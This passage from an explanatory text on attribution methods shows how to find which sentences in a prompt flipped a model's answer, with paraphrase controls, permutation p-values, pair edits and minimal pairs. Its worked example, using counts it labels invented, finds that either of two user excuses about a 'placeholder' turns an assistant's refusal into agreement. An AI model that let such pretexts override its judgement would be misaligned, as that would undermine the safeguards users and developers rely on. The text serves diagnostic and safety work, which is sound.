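Strong effects still pass the paraphrase control. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases. Small effects can also pass. Changing a biography from male to female lowered a model's log-odds of labelling the person a professor rather than a nurse by about 0.5, although it reversed almost no answers. Paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which makes the control too strict, so failing the test doesn't prove that an edit had no effect.

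### Checking a single case

None of these studies starts from a sudden change in a conversation. The tests with planted rules come closest, because one code word switches the model's answer. Their main finding, that leave-one-out misses interchangeable causes, should carry over because it follows from how leave-one-out is calculated. The rankings of methods probably won't, because they come from small models with fixed answers or from summaries. An analyst with a particular transcript therefore has to test its top-ranked units directly.

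Suppose the user's last message in the landlord conversation is 25 sentences long, and the highest-scoring sentences are the deadline and the two excuses. The analyst replaces each with neutral text of similar length, then samples 200 replies and counts how many agree. The analyst should use a different removal rule from the one used for the attribution, and write the replacements before seeing any results.

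The controls are 19 random sentences of similar length, replaced in the same way, and 19 paraphrases of the message that change about as many tokens as the edit does. These counts are invented.

| Version of the message | Replies that agree, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original | 190 |
| Deadline replaced | 171 |
| "It's only a placeholder" replaced | 186 |
| "She will replace it with her own" replaced | 183 |
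| 19 random sentences, one at a time | 168 to 195 |
| 19 paraphrases of matching size | 164 to 194 |

Replacing the deadline lowers the rate of agreement by 9.5 percentage points, which is about three standard errors, so random sampling alone is an unlikely explanation. But suppose that four of the 19 paraphrases and two of the random replacements lowered the count to 171 or less. The analyst can calculate how unusual the edit is among the controls:

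p = (controls with at least as large an effect + 1) / (number of controls + 1)

This gives 5/20 = 0.25 against the paraphrases and 3/20 = 0.15 against the random sentences. The deadline's effect is no larger than that of an ordinary change in wording, and the excuses appear to have even less effect.

When editing single sentences has no effect, the next step is to edit them in pairs. The three sentences form three pairs, and each pair needs controls that replace two random sentences or paraphrase twice as much text.

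| Version of the message | Replies that agree, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Deadline and "It's only a placeholder" replaced | 168 |
| Deadline and "She will replace it with her own" replaced | 165 |
| Both excuses replaced | 14 |
| 19 random pairs of sentences | 165 to 194 |
| 19 paraphrases of matching size | 158 to 193 |

Replacing both excuses lowers the log-odds of agreement by about 5.5, while the most disruptive paraphrase lowers them by about 1.6. The p-value against each set of controls is 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest possible with 19 controls. Either excuse alone is enough, so a developer has to deal with both.

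The whole check covers 83 versions of the message and takes 16,600 replies. Because the decisive effect is so large, the analyst could first run every version with 50 replies and add more only where the result is close. Testing all 300 pairs of the 25 sentences would take 60,000 replies, so it makes sense to start with the highest-scoring sentences and any that repeat the same idea. If the analyst tries many pairs and keeps the one with the largest effect, that pair needs to be tested again on new replies, just as a change point does.

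The analyst can also test in the opposite direction by replacing all 25 sentences with neutral text, confirming that the assistant declines again, and putting one excuse back. If the assistant then agrees in 176 of 200 replies, the excuse is sufficient without the rest of the message. If it still declines, the excuse works only together with something else in the message.

When neither single edits nor pairs of edits have an effect, the influence may be spread over many sentences, in which case replacing larger blocks will show it. If the assistant still agrees after the whole window is replaced, either the cause lies outside the window or the model's earlier replies have already settled the outcome.

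### Minimal pairs as an alternative

An analyst who already suspects a particular word can skip attribution and compare two texts that differ only in that word. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) use such pairs in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* to check whether a model distinguishes correct from incorrect sentences for the expected reason. They compute *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly, token by token for both texts. They then calculate what share of the difference comes from the words that differ. If the differences are 1.2 for these words and 0.8 for the rest, the share is 60%.

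The tests covered four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes. The distinguishing words had more influence than other words, but on the grammar and stereotype tasks they explained at most about half of the difference. For ambiguous sentences, they sometimes explained all of it. Models could score well on a task without concentrating the difference on the expected words.

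Prins and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on other cues. That is plausible, but part of the difference would fall on other words even in a model that used exactly the right cue, because changing one word also changes how predictable the later ones are. For example, "replace" is easier to predict after "It's only a placeholder" than after "It's only a letter".

For a sudden change, the analyst can also measure how swapping a word in the prompt affects each token of the reply. This takes two runs of the model, one with "placeholder" in the prompt and one with "letter", to compare the log-probability of every token in the recorded reply. If the difference is concentrated on the first word, "Sure", the swapped word affected the decision to agree. If it is spread over the text of the letter, the word mostly affected the content.

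A minimal pair doesn't require choosing coalitions, weights or a surrogate. But it tests only the word the analyst thought to change, so it misses a decisive sentence that nobody suspected. Like leave-one-out, it also misses causes that can substitute for each other. Swapping a word edits the prompt, so it needs the same paraphrase controls as other edits.
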